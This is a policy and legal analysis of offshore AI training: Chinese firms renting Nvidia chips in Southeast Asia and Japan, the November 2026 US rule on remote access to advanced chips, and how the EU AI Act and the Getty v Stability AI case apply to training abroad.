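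The Irish Times carried a *Financial Times* report on Alibaba and ByteDance under the title *China's tech giants take AI model training offshore to tap Nvidia chips*. The report relied on two unnamed people with direct knowledge, who said that training abroad had grown steadily since April 2025, when the US government restricted sales of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for China. Nvidia declined to comment, and Alibaba and ByteDance did not respond.

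The same report describes two limits on the practice. Chinese companies may not take private data out of the country, so a model customised with a Chinese client's own records has to be trained in China. DeepSeek, one of China's best-known developers, trained in China on Nvidia chips it had bought before the bans, while working with Huawei on Chinese chips. A ban on such rentals would therefore hurt Alibaba and ByteDance more than DeepSeek.

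Press reports also identified Tencent as the customer in Japan. Tan values the deal at $1.2 billion, or about $80,000 per chip, which suggests a contract lasting several years.

ByteDance's arrangement with Aolani is the largest of the five. TechRepublic's *ByteDance’s $2.5B AI Chip Deal Tests US Export Controls* (2026) values the project at more than $2.5 billion and says that Aolani previously had only about $100 million of hardware. A company that size could hardly have financed the purchase without a customer like ByteDance, which raises the question of how independent Aolani is. Relying on a large customer does not affect the result of the headquarters test, which depends on where the buyer and its parent are based. Nvidia reportedly confirmed that it had no objection and said that the deal complied with US rules. TechRepublic took this from another news site, but it is still the closest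 that any of these arrangements comes to being confirmed by a company.

Tan calls the evidence that Chinese companies rent abroad "solid". That seems fair for the practice as a whole, which people in the industry discuss openly. Gary Wojtaszek, a director of the Chinese data center company GDS, told Asia Times that a Chinese company can export its data, train a model abroad, and import the result. He sits on the boards of several companies that sell data center space, so he has an interest in presenting the practice as normal. The evidence for individual deals is weaker because it comes mostly from unnamed sources.

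The deals also differ greatly in how much training they allow. If each Blackwell chip sustains about 40 percent of its rated speed at 16-bit precision, which is fairly typical for large training runs, INF Tech's 2,300 chips would need about 18 months to reach 10^26 operations, Tencent's 15,000 about three months, and ByteDance's 36,000 about five weeks. Tan notes that INF Tech has enough chips to adapt an advanced model but far too few to train a new one at the frontier. That limit was a good reason not to worry in 2025, but it doesn't apply to the ByteDance deal.

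The AI Diffusion Rule would probably have stopped or shrunk the two largest deals. Datasection would have had to promise not to rent out capacity on the scale that Tencent obtained. ByteDance's cluster has a TPP of about 1.3 billion, more than the 790 million that BIS would have allowed Malaysia for three years, so Aolani would have needed to pass the security review to get a larger allowance. INF Tech's chips would have used only about a tenth of Indonesia's cap.

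### Rental and smuggling

Smuggling moves the chips themselves, usually with false papers about the buyer or destination. In early 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud in one such case. Its government said servers that may have contained Nvidia chips went from the United States to Singapore and then to Malaysia, but said it did not know where they ended up, according to Fortune's *Malaysia is verifying media reports* (2025). Local media linked the case to DeepSeek.

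Renting and smuggling can overlap, because a data center might rent out some of its chips and secretly ship others to China. US officials have looked into whether this happened at Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought large numbers of Nvidia chips. In the five rentals, however, nobody has produced evidence that chips went to China. According to Asia Times, even in the hard-drive case the company did not appear to break any law.

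Asia Times also reports that some Chinese companies can place their own server cabinets in Southeast Asian data centers. A Chinese company that owned advanced chips in Johor, rather than renting them, would normally have needed a US licence to get them. An inspector visiting the data center would see the same racks whether the chips were owned or rented, and would need the purchase records to tell whether anyone had broken the rules.

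### What the host governments gained and said

Renting out chips brings substantial investment to the host countries. Tan expects the Southeast Asian data center market to exceed $30 billion by 2030 and reports that large American cloud companies are investing more than $21 billion in AI infrastructure across Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand. Much of the region's capacity will serve Chinese customers on contracts of five to seven years. Ending those contracts early would leave expensive data centers without tenants, so each new one gives its host country more reason to resist a ban.

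On 18 June 2025, after the hard-drive story, Malaysia's trade ministry said it was checking whether anyone had broken Malaysian law. But it said that servers with AI chips were not controlled goods in Malaysia and that data centers were "free to make their own commercial decisions". It also offered to help other governments monitor trade covered by their own export controls. China's foreign ministry responded to the story by saying it opposed any attempt to coerce other countries into restricting cooperation with China.

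The next month Malaysia tightened its rules on chips. From 14 July 2025, anyone who exported American AI chips from Malaysia, or moved them through the country, needed a permit and had to give 30 days' notice. The ministry used the Strategic Trade Act, which Malaysia had passed in 2010 after the Khan network's centrifuge factory. The permit helped with the smuggling that worried the United States but did not affect Chinese companies that used the chips inside Malaysia. This suited Malaysia because the rentals brought in the money.

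Singapore was mainly concerned with its reputation as a trading centre. About a fifth of Nvidia's revenue in the year to January 2026 came from Singapore, according to Asia Times, but many companies only receive their invoices there. In February 2025 a government minister said that products physically delivered to the country accounted for less than 1 percent of Nvidia's revenue.

### Whether to allow rental

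Critics argue that rental defeats the purpose of the chip controls. They say it makes little sense to refuse to sell China a B200 because of what a Chinese developer could train on it, then let that developer train the same model on a B200 in Malaysia. Mike Lawler, a Republican congressman, called cloud rental the "weakest link" in US export controls. He sponsored the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS treat remote access as an export. The House of Representatives passed a version in 2024 that stalled in the Senate, then passed a revised one in January 2026.

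Tan adds that if Chinese companies could not rent Blackwells, permission to buy H200s would be worth more to them, and the United States could ask for more in return. The critics also worry that American chips help Chinese developers catch up with their American competitors.

Supporters of rental, including Nvidia, which has an interest in selling chips, say that it keeps Chinese companies dependent on American technology. A company that trains on Nvidia's chips has less reason to help Huawei improve its chips. The US government could also cut off access when it mattered most. Tan thinks the government could do this only once, because Chinese companies would then commit fully to domestic chips.

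This dependence is less useful to the United States if it can't easily cut off access. Once the chips are in Malaysia and Malaysian-owned, the US government can block new ones and threaten to put the operator on the Entity List, but it can't switch off the existing ones. Under contracts of five to seven years, a Chinese company could keep training on them for years. DeepSeek's stockpile also suggests that companies prepare when they expect to lose access.

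The other claimed benefit of letting Chinese companies rent chips is that the US could gather intelligence on how they use them. American cloud providers generally say they don't monitor what customers run, but Tan points out that they are technically able to, and that US surveillance law lets the government obtain information from them about foreigners abroad. This is a reasonable argument for letting Chinese companies rent from Amazon or Microsoft, but a much weaker one for letting them rent from Aolani or Indosat, because a US court can't as easily order those companies to hand over records. Tan suspects that this is why Chinese companies prefer data centers outside the United States.

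A ban also faces practical objections. BIS already struggles to enforce its controls on physical chips, so cloud companies would have to do most of the checking, and some might switch to Chinese suppliers to avoid this. That risk seems small for now because, as Tan also reports, Chinese chip makers have very few AI chips to spare for export. A ban that covered only foreign data centers might also push Chinese customers towards American ones, where they would still have access to advanced chips but would be easier to monitor.

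By the spring of 2026, the critics seem to have had the better case on large clusters. The ByteDance deal alone could support a training run of 10^26 operations about every five weeks, on chips the company could not legally import into China. The case for leaving small rentals alone was stronger, since a few thousand chips add little to what Chinese companies can already do at home, and checking every customer would be expensive.

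## The US rule of November 2026 on remote access to chips

BIS largely closed the rental route on 19 November 2026, when its rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* took effect. It is an interim final rule, so it binds companies immediately, even though BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027. BIS (2026) said the rule aims to stop companies from using data centers in third countries to get around existing restrictions.

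The same announcement said that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed BIS to issue it. *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), an analysis by the American law firm WilmerHale, takes this as a sign that the government was divided. BIS still has to decide the licence applications and interpret the rule's vague terms, so its enthusiasm for the rule may matter.

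The new rule also formally repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including its control on model weights (Holland & Knight, *Controls In The Cloud*, 2026). A Chinese company that manages to train a model abroad no longer faces that control when it brings the weights home, and the United States now relies almost entirely on controlling the chips.

### How US law claims a chip made in Taiwan

Nvidia designs the B200 in California, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes it, and a Malaysian company may install it in Johor without the chip entering the United States. The United States claims authority over the chip under the foreign direct product rule, which covers goods made with American technology.

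The version for AI chips is section 734.9(h) of the US export regulations. It asks three things about a chip:

1. How was it made? The chip must be the direct product of certain American technology or software, or come from a plant whose key equipment is. TSMC's advanced plants use American machines, so their chips generally meet this condition.
2. How powerful is it? It must meet the performance limits that BIS sets for advanced chips and the servers that contain them.
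3. Where is it going? The rule once covered only certain countries, along with companies headquartered in some of them. According to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*, the AI Diffusion Rule extended it to the whole world.

Morrison Foerster points out that BIS kept this worldwide scope when it repealed the rest of the AI Diffusion Rule. Without it, a chip that went straight from Taiwan to an ordinary Malaysian company might have been outside US export law, and BIS could not have restricted its later use.

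A chip that is subject to the regulations stays subject to them after delivery. Sending it from Malaysia to Thailand is a "reexport", and changing its user or purpose inside Malaysia is a "transfer (in-country)". Foreign-made products are usually exempt if their American content is small enough, under the *de minimis* rule. The new data center control has no such exemption, so a Malaysian company can't avoid it by building the chips into its own server.

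This resembles the American claim over European turbines in the pipeline dispute of 1982, which was also based on the use of American designs. The new claim fits the accepted grounds of jurisdiction no better than that one did. But Taiwan has not fought it as Britain and France did in 1982, and TSMC has good reason to obey, because it needs American equipment and sells much of its output to American companies. TSMC stopped supplying Huawei in 2020, after BIS extended the foreign direct product rule to chips made for that company.

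TSMC can refuse a prohibited order only if it recognises it as one. In 2024, analysts found a TSMC-made component in a Huawei AI processor, and another Chinese company had apparently ordered that component. The November rule therefore also tightens the checks that foundries (contract chip makers) must carry out on chip designers. Holland & Knight notes that, as a side effect, designers based in Israel can't qualify as "authorized" and face immediate disruption unless BIS has already approved them.

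### The control on data centers

The main new provision, section 744.24, requires a licence to export, reexport or transfer advanced chips if the supplier knows they are going to a data center that provides, or is about to provide, more than 12 million aggregate TPP of computing power to or for companies from the restricted countries. BIS reviews applications case by case. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), none of the standing exceptions in the export regulations apply.

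The control covers AI chips such as the H100, H200 and B200, servers that contain them, and related software and technology. It does not cover high-bandwidth memory, a component of these chips, when a supplier sells it separately.

The headquarters test determines which customers the rule covers. Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) counts 22 restricted countries. The words "to or for" extend the control to intermediaries. If a Singapore start-up rents 1,000 B200s to train a model for a Shanghai bank, the chips count as serving the bank.

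Holland & Knight quotes a broader passage from the rule's preamble, which covers a customer "providing SI models to a D:5 company". (SI stands for "super intelligence", the government's term for AI.) Read literally, this could include a Japanese developer with one Chinese client among hundreds. BIS probably did not intend to license every such business, but the quoted words set no minimum amount of business with D:5 companies.

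Under US export law, a supplier "knows" something if it is aware of a high probability that the thing is true. To show that it lacked knowledge, a supplier must now obtain the data center's know-your-customer checks and be able to give them to BIS. If the data center can't or won't provide enough information, BIS presumes that the supplier knew of a prohibited use, unless the supplier resolves the doubt before shipping. A data center that keeps its customers secret may therefore struggle to buy chips, even if all those customers are Malaysian.

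These checks must cover any direct or indirect ownership or control by people or companies from the restricted countries. This is wider than the headquarters test, and lawyers disagree about whether ownership or control alone makes a customer restricted. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) treats either as enough, while WilmerHale mentions only headquarters. In the earlier example of a Singapore company half-owned by two Chinese firms, the data center would clearly have to report the shareholders, but it's uncertain whether it would need a licence to serve the company.

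BIS adds together the chips in data centers that share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a unified whole, even if only a digital network connects them. An operator therefore can't avoid the threshold by dividing a customer's chips among several such sites.

**Later changes of use.** Suppose a Malaysian operator buys 1,000 B200s to serve local hospitals, loses some of that business, and rents 400 of the chips to a company in Shenzhen. BIS treats the change as an in-country transfer that needs a licence, even though no chip has moved. Whoever has the chips must obtain the licence, including an operator that bought them second-hand.

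National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) adds that suppliers who ship without a licence must warn the recipient about this duty. BIS can also notify a company that it needs a licence for a particular customer or country, even if the company has not discovered the risk itself.

### What 12 million TPP allows

TPP is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. A B200 performs about 2,250 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 36,000. A cluster of B200s therefore crosses the 12 million threshold at its 334th chip, and a cluster of H100s, which have a TPP of 15,832 each, crosses it at its 758th.

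| Cluster, counted as B200s | Aggregate TPP | Compared with the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 333 chips | 11.99 million | Just below |
| 334 chips | 12.02 million | Just above |
| INF Tech in Indonesia, 2,300 chips | 82.8 million | About 7 times |
| Tencent in Japan, 15,000 chips | 540 million | 45 times |
| ByteDance in Malaysia, 36,000 chips | 1.3 billion | 108 times |

The threshold is much lower than it would need to be to stop only frontier training. National Law Review points out that the AI Diffusion Rule would have let each customer buy 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence, more than twice the new threshold.

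Still, a cluster just below the threshold can do useful work. At 40 percent of their rated speed, 333 B200s perform about 3 × 10^17 operations a second. In 90 days, the cluster would complete about 2.3 × 10^24 operations. It would need more than ten years to reach 10^26.

For comparison, DeepSeek reported that its V3 model of December 2024 used 37 billion parameters for each token (a short piece of text) and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token gives a total of about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. The 333 chips could complete that in a little over four months, or perhaps half the time with 8-bit arithmetic. V3 was a strong model when it was released but is far from the frontier in late 2026. The threshold thus allows users to adapt models, run them, and train modest ones, but blocks the clusters that most worried critics of rental.

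A company could try to combine many small rentals. About 43 clusters of 333 chips could together perform 10^26 operations in 90 days if the connections between them caused no delay. In practice the connections would slow the work considerably, because chips in a training run have to exchange results constantly. The clusters might also count as linked data centers once the customer joined them over a network. But a supplier that saw only one of the 43 would have little chance of knowing they were joined, especially if each rental were in a different company's name.

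It is also unclear whose use counts towards the 12 million TPP. If ten unrelated Chinese companies each rent 100 B200s at one site, they use 3.6 million TPP each and 36 million together. WilmerHale describes a combined total for all the restricted companies at a data center, which would make a licence necessary. National Law Review's summary refers to access for "a company", which suggests a separate count for each. The difference matters a lot to an ordinary cloud provider with many small customers, and BIS should settle it after the comment period.

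### Existing rentals and recommender systems

Data centers that already provide "significant" computing power to restricted companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence to continue. After that, operators without a licence may "face future export restrictions", according to Morrison Foerster. A separate clause gives shipments already on their way 30 days to arrive under the old rules.

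The 90-day clause is poorly drafted. BIS does not define "significant" separately, although it seems to mean more than 12 million TPP. WilmerHale also notes that BIS did not identify which existing prohibition these licences would lift. This matters because a data center that has served the same Chinese customer since 2025 isn't importing anything or changing how it uses its chips. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) adds that it is unclear which existing arrangements qualify for the 90 days.

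Ninety days is also enough time for a large training run. Tencent's cluster could perform about 10^26 operations before the deadline, and ByteDance's more than twice as many, if all the chips were installed and running from the start. A shorter period would have disrupted more lawful business. But a state that wanted to stop a particular run would need a way to halt it at once, which this clause doesn't provide.

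The rule makes one exception, for data centers that provide computing power only for a "commercial recommender system". This means software that only ranks, filters or suggests products, services or content, such as the system that chooses the next video on TikTok. The software can't generate new content, and the supplier must report the arrangement to BIS.

The exception is valuable to ByteDance, which could keep renting large clusters for TikTok's video feed. It would also be the hardest part of the rule for an inspector to check, because a customer can switch the same chips from ranking videos to training a language model. The operator would have to monitor the customer's jobs, or at least their patterns of computing and network use.

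### Licences for five countries and the question of the UAE

Unlike the data center control, which depends on who uses the chips, a second new requirement applies whoever the customer is. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within those countries. BIS says these countries present a higher risk of chips being diverted to prohibited users, and it may add other countries.

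Companies headquartered in the United States, and subsidiaries with an American ultimate parent, don't need this licence. Their suppliers must instead send BIS detailed monthly reports. An American cloud company can therefore keep expanding in Johor fairly easily, while a Malaysian competitor has to apply for a licence for each purchase. BIS can refuse the next purchase or attach conditions about remote users to the licence, which it couldn't do when Aolani bought the chips that ByteDance uses. Japan is not on the list, so only the data center control affects Datasection, Tencent's supplier there.

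Holland & Knight reports a sixth country, the United Arab Emirates (UAE), with an exception for transactions between preapproved companies. The other law firms' summaries don't list the UAE among the new destinations, and WilmerHale, Morrison Foerster and Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) all name the same five countries.

An older requirement probably explains much of the difference. In October 2023 BIS extended its chip licence requirements to the UAE and several of its neighbours, according to Mondaq's *US Government Revises Comprehensive Export Controls On Semiconductors And Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023). The AI Diffusion Rule replaced those country requirements with a worldwide one. Morrison Foerster says the November rule restored them when it removed the worldwide one. So a supplier appears to need a licence for the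 UAE, but this is mostly a return to the 2023 rules. The exception for preapproved companies may be new, though only Holland & Knight describes it.

### Whether BIS has this power

BIS acts under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets it control the export, reexport and in-country transfer of goods, software and technology. The Act doesn't mention renting computing power. BIS said in its 2009 opinion that a provider of computing capacity ships nothing to the user.

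The Remote Access Security Act was supposed to fill this gap. The House passed it 369 to 22 in January 2026, but the Senate has not. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and supporters would then have to reintroduce it. WilmerHale notes that BIS had itself argued for the bill, apparently because it believed it needed the change in law.

This is awkward for BIS but does not settle the matter. Agencies sometimes ask Congress to confirm a power they think they already have, because a clear statute is easier to defend. BIS can also argue that the new rule doesn't regulate the rental itself. Formally, the licence covers delivering a chip or changing its use, and BIS has long restricted goods according to what the buyer will do with them. Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) therefore describes the rule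 as narrowing the 2009 position without fully overturning it.

On this argument, BIS's power looks strongest over new deliveries, because it could refuse to let a chip go to a data center with Chinese customers much as it could refuse a sale to a weapons plant. It plausibly also has power over a later change in a chip's use, if the chip was validly under American jurisdiction to begin with. Its power is weakest over rentals that began before the rule, because continuing a rental involves no delivery or transfer.

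A court may not decide the question soon. The 2018 Act exempts BIS's export-control work from the statute that companies normally use to challenge federal agencies. A company would probably have to raise the point as a defence against a penalty, or persuade a judge that BIS had plainly exceeded its powers. Few companies that depend on American chips will want to be the first to try.

### Rentals that BIS says were already unlawful

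The preamble to the November rule also makes a claim about the rule that introduced the headquarters test, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). That rule required a licence to send advanced chips abroad "for an entity" headquartered in a restricted country. Most companies thought "entity" meant the buyer or recipient of the chips.

BIS, as quoted by Holland & Knight, now says that the phrase always had a wider meaning. On this reading, a chip is "for" a Chinese company if the company bought it directly or indirectly, or if the company was the "exclusive or primary" remote user, with more than 50 percent of the data center's total computing power. BIS advises companies that broke the requirement on this reading to report themselves.

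The older control and the new one therefore catch different rentals:

| B200s rented by one Chinese company | Over 12 million TPP? | Over 50 percent of the data center? |
|---|---|---|
| 333 of 333 | No | Yes |
| 333 of 10,000 | No | No |
| 2,300 of 10,000 | Yes | No |
| 15,000 of 15,000 | Yes | Yes |

As the first row shows, a small data center built for one Chinese customer might need a licence under the 2023 rule even if it has fewer than 334 B200s and so falls below the new threshold. Renting a small cluster inside a large data center with many other customers is safer.

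If BIS is right about 2023, the Tencent and ByteDance arrangements probably needed licences from the start, because each customer seems to have taken most or all of the chips. The civil penalty for an export violation can be up to twice the value of the transaction, which in theory would be $5 billion for a project worth $2.5 billion.

The evidence is mostly against BIS's claims about earlier deals. The 2023 wording did not clearly withdraw its earlier advice that renting out computing capacity was outside the regulations. Its May 2025 warning about training AI models for Chinese companies was an obvious place to say that ordinary rentals were illegal, but it mentioned only weapons and military intelligence. Morrison Foerster calls the claims "contestable", and National Law Review openly mocks them.

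American courts are generally reluctant to uphold a penalty when the company had no fair notice of what the law required, so large fines for old rentals seem unlikely. BIS may find the claim more useful as a threat. An operator that expects to keep applying for licences for years has a reason to end or disclose a doubtful rental now rather than argue about the meaning of "for". But by disclosing it, the operator would more or less be accepting BIS's interpretation.

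### Data centers in the United States

The rule does not cover data centers inside the United States, because a chip that stays in Virginia has not been exported and an in-country transfer can take place only in a foreign country. A company in Shanghai could apparently rent 10,000 B200s in Virginia without a licence under section 744.24, while renting them from the same American provider in Singapore would require one. WilmerHale confirms that American companies get no exemption for data centers they run abroad.

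This could be a deliberate choice, since it steers large rentals to a place where the US government can enforce its rules. It could equally result from the limits of the 2018 Act, which covers things leaving the country. Many Chinese companies may be unwilling to train there because the government could easily read their data or cut them off.

The rule also does not restrict American developers. A Californian company that wanted to escape a future US cap on training could rent any number of chips in Malaysia, and section 744.24 would not apply because the company is not from a restricted country. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer mentions recent comments by the president about restricting American companies' data centers abroad, but it is unclear whether any policy will follow.

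### Megaspeed and the position of the host countries

On 24 November, five days after the rule took effect, BIS put Megaspeed on the Entity List. According to press reports, the company had split off from a Chinese video-game business in 2023, before it bought its Nvidia chips. According to the rule's preamble, the new customer checks are partly meant to stop companies from avoiding the rule through "corporate restructurings or spinoffs".

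The listing cuts Megaspeed off from new American chips unless BIS grants a licence, but it does not remove the chips already in its data centers. While the Affiliates Rule is suspended, BIS would have to name Megaspeed's subsidiaries too to restrict them, or rely on the new licence requirement for Malaysia, Indonesia and Singapore.

The rule gives host governments no duties, but it puts them in a difficult position. In June 2025, Malaysia promised to leave commercial decisions to its data centers and to help other governments monitor controlled goods. Those promises were compatible at the time. Now that BIS controls how a chip is used after delivery, an operator's commercial decision to accept a Chinese customer may break an American export control. BIS officials would need Malaysia's consent to visit the data center and check.

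Operators may also face lawsuits from their customers. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer warns that existing rental contracts may not give operators the information or protection they now need. Under the English approach, which has strongly influenced Singapore's courts, a foreign ban generally excuses a company from a contract only if the work is illegal where it is done. Malaysia allows operators in Johor to rent out chips. Unless the contract has a clause about export controls, an operator that cut off a Chinese customer to comply with US rules could lose in a local court, much as Sensor did in 1982.

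China could add to that pressure by using its 2021 blocking rules to let Chinese customers claim compensation from operators that obey the American rule. But a Malaysian operator with no property in China would worry far less about such a judgment than about losing access to Nvidia's next chips. Negotiation may be more effective, since the United States suspended the Affiliates Rule for a year to get rare earths and could easily do the same with an interim rule whose comment period is still open.

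## Rules that apply where a model is sold

The American rule of November 2026 relies on control of the chips, which few governments have. A government without that control can instead set conditions for selling a model to its residents. Similarly, a toy that fails the European Union's safety rules can't be sold in Paris, wherever it was made. The legal basis is mostly territorial, because the sale happens within the country, but a government can fall back on effects jurisdiction for suppliers whose staff and servers are all abroad.

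The EU's AI Act is the best-known law that applies to AI models based on where they are sold. *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*, a note on the Act's history, describes more than three years of work after the first draft, with disputes over the Act's scope and enforcement.

### Which foreign developers the AI Act covers

Article 2 of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act applies the law to any company that places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, can do many kinds of task. Supplying a model for free also counts if it is part of a commercial activity. The Act's recitals, the introductory paragraphs that explain its purpose, list online access as one way to place a model on the market. The Act therefore covers a Californian company that trains a model in Malaysia and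 lets a customer in Lyon query it online, even if the model's weights never enter the EU.

Article 2 also covers AI systems, meaning products built around a model, when the provider and the user are both outside the EU but "the output produced by the AI system is used in the Union". According to Recital 22, this clause is meant to stop companies from avoiding the rules on high-risk systems by contracting the work out. For example, a German employer might send job applications to a contractor outside the EU, whose software ranks the candidates. The clause applies because the employer uses the ranking to decide whom to interview in Germany, even though the software never enters the EU.

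Article 2 requires only that someone in the EU uses a system's output, while the recital refers to output "intended" for use there. The difference matters to a foreign company whose customer forwards an AI-generated report to Brussels without the company's knowledge. A court would probably hesitate to punish a company that had no way of knowing.

The output clause does little to limit offshore training for now. It applies to systems, so the special duties for general-purpose models still apply only if someone places the model on the EU market. Most of the rules for high-risk systems have also been delayed. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) amended the Act in July, and the National Law Review reports that high-risk duties now start in December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system.

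### Copyright duties for training abroad

Article 53 of the AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law. They must, for example, respect the choice of authors and publishers who have opted out of automated data collection. Recital 106 applies this duty "regardless of the jurisdiction" where the copying for training took place, so that no developer gains an advantage in the EU by training under laxer rules.

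Recital 106 is contentious because copyright is territorial. Copying a photograph onto a server in Virginia may break American law, but it doesn't infringe the photographer's French copyright. Supporters of the recital can answer that the EU is only setting a condition of sale, as it does for toys. Even so, the condition discourages conduct that was lawful where it happened. Its legal basis is also weak, because only the recital mentions training abroad, and a recital can't create a duty that the articles don't contain.

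Even if the EU's courts accept recital 106, it gives the photographer no right to sue over the copying in Virginia. Enforcement would be up to the European Commission, which can penalise a developer for having no adequate policy.

### Training runs above 10^25 operations

The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. The run of 10^26 FLOP in the opening example would exceed this tenfold. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will cross it. It can argue that its model is not so risky after all. If the Commission disagrees, the developer must:

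- test the model, including with deliberate attempts to make it misbehave
- assess and reduce the systemic risks it may pose in the EU
- track serious incidents and report them
- protect the model and the hardware it runs on against theft and attack.

A developer that meets all four requirements may train a model of any size and sell it in the EU.

A developer's duties during the training run itself are less clear. Commission guidelines from July 2025 treat a model's life as starting with its main training run, so some duties could begin then. But Article 2 exempts research and development before a model goes on the market. A developer with no firm plans to sell in Europe could claim that it has no duties to the Commission yet, and that claim would be hard to disprove.

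### The representative, the fines and the power to withdraw a model

A developer based outside the EU must appoint an authorised representative inside it before placing a general-purpose model on the EU market. The representative keeps the technical documents for ten years and answers questions from the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. If the developer appears to be failing to meet its obligations, the representative must resign and tell the AI Office why. Developers of open-source models don't need a representative unless the model poses a systemic risk.

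Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine these developers up to 3 percent of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could owe up to €600 million. A new offshore subsidiary with hardly any sales might owe no more than €15 million, but the law's wording leaves open whether the Commission could also count its parent's turnover. The Commission can also demand access to a model to evaluate it, and can require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it.

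For most large companies, losing access to the EU market is probably a greater threat than a fine. In March 2023 the Italian data-protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy, added privacy notices and an age check, and reopened it about four weeks later. The authority could act without knowing where OpenAI had trained the model or getting permission to visit a data center.

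### Getty's claim about training in the UK

A rule that depends on where the copying took place is much easier to escape. Getty Images, which licenses photographs, found this after it sued Stability AI in the English High Court in January 2023. Stability had helped develop Stable Diffusion, a model that makes images from written prompts, and accepted that at least some of Getty's photographs were used in training.

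Stability was incorporated in England, so the UK could have relied on its nationality to regulate what it did abroad. But UK copyright law restricts copying in the UK, whoever does it, and doesn't cover copying by an English company abroad. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith (2025), in *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited*, describes how Stability gave researchers from a Munich university internet access to a cluster of Amazon servers outside the UK, which they used to work on the first public version of the model.

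Getty had no direct evidence of copying in the UK. Bird & Bird's *Stability AI defeats Getty Images copyright claims in first of its kind*, an account by Stability's lawyers, says that Getty inferred the copying from Stability being registered and having developers there. Getty detailed this claim only seven weeks before the trial, which the judge considered very late.

Mondaq's *Getty Images vs. Stability AI* explains that Stability kept limited records, which made it hard to establish what had happened where. At trial, Stability's witnesses testified that all the training ran on cloud servers abroad and that nobody had needed to download the training data in the UK. Getty dropped the claim shortly before closing submissions. It is also suing in the United States, where Mondaq says most of the training took place.

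The High Court therefore never decided whether training on unlicensed photographs infringes UK copyright, or even where Stability had trained the model. The University of London's *AI, Copyright and the Limits of UK Law* (2026) concludes that companies can train abroad and "UK copyright law will not reach them". That seems right for training done entirely abroad. A developer that copied part of the data to an office in London would be in a weaker position if the copyright owner could prove the copying.

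### Getty's claim about the finished model

Getty also argued that Stability had imported an "infringing copy" by offering the model's weights for download in the UK. Under the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, an imported article can count as an infringing copy if making it in the UK would have infringed copyright. This covers, for example, pirated books printed abroad. Getty said it also covered the weights, because training the model in the UK would have involved copying Getty's photographs.

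Lewis Silkin's *A mark of progress* (2025) calls this a novel attempt to get around the territorial limits of copyright. If it had worked, every generative model trained on unlicensed material might have infringed copyright once someone downloaded it in the UK.

Smith, the judge, accepted half of the argument on 4 November 2025. She held that an "article" need not be a physical object, because Parliament meant to protect authors however people store copies of their work. But she also held that an infringing copy must be a copy, relying on an earlier case about a memory chip in a games console, which was an infringing copy only while it held the copied game. Getty accepted that Stable Diffusion's weights did not store its photographs. Training on the photographs had changed the weights, but the weights had never contained one, so Smith rejected the claim.

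The result might be different for a model that has memorised its training material. A week after the Getty ruling, a Munich court held that OpenAI's models contained copies of German song lyrics, which they could reproduce almost word for word. Unlike Getty, the copyright owners, represented by the collecting society GEMA, had argued that the models stored their works.

Getty won a small part of its trade mark claim because some versions of Stable Diffusion had produced images with imitations of its watermarks for users in the UK. Where the model was trained did not matter to that part of the claim. Liability for a model's output could become important in the EU too. According to Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion*, an adviser to the EU's highest court has suggested that Google could be liable for answers from its Gemini model that infringe copyright. The court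 does not have to follow this advice.

### The appeal

In *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* (Smith, 2025), the judge gave Getty permission in December 2025 to appeal on the meaning of "infringing copy", which no court had considered for an AI model. She refused Stability permission to appeal on trade marks. She also ordered the record to state that Getty had abandoned its training claim, so that nobody could later suggest the court had ruled on it.

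The appeal reached the Court of Appeal in late 2026. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions* announced the hearing, and Legal 500's *The Gruffalo Goes To Court* (2026) still called the appeal "current" on 23 November. Mondaq expected a decision in spring or summer 2027 and doubted the judge's finding on intangible articles, because a file in "the cloud" is always on a physical server. Stability can ask the appeal judges to reconsider that finding.

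Even if Getty wins, the ruling might not cover most uses of Stable Diffusion. As Mondaq points out, most people use the model through a website that runs on servers abroad, so Stability could argue that it imports nothing. The AI Act avoids this problem because it treats online access as a way of placing a model on the market.

### Models that never go on sale

A developer can avoid rules on sales by not selling its model. The EU AI Act's recitals exempt a model that its developer uses only for internal processes, if those processes aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. A trading firm that trained a large model in Malaysia and used it there to invest its own money would probably have no obligations under the Act.

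The rules are harder to apply when a developer keeps its largest model in-house, uses it to generate training data for a smaller one, and sells the smaller one in the EU. The larger model may be "essential" to that product. Under the recitals, computing power used to generate synthetic data counts towards the 10^25 FLOP threshold, but it is unclear whether the computing power used to train the larger model also counts. If it doesn't, the developer might be able to sell the smaller model in the EU without taking on the systemic-risk duties.

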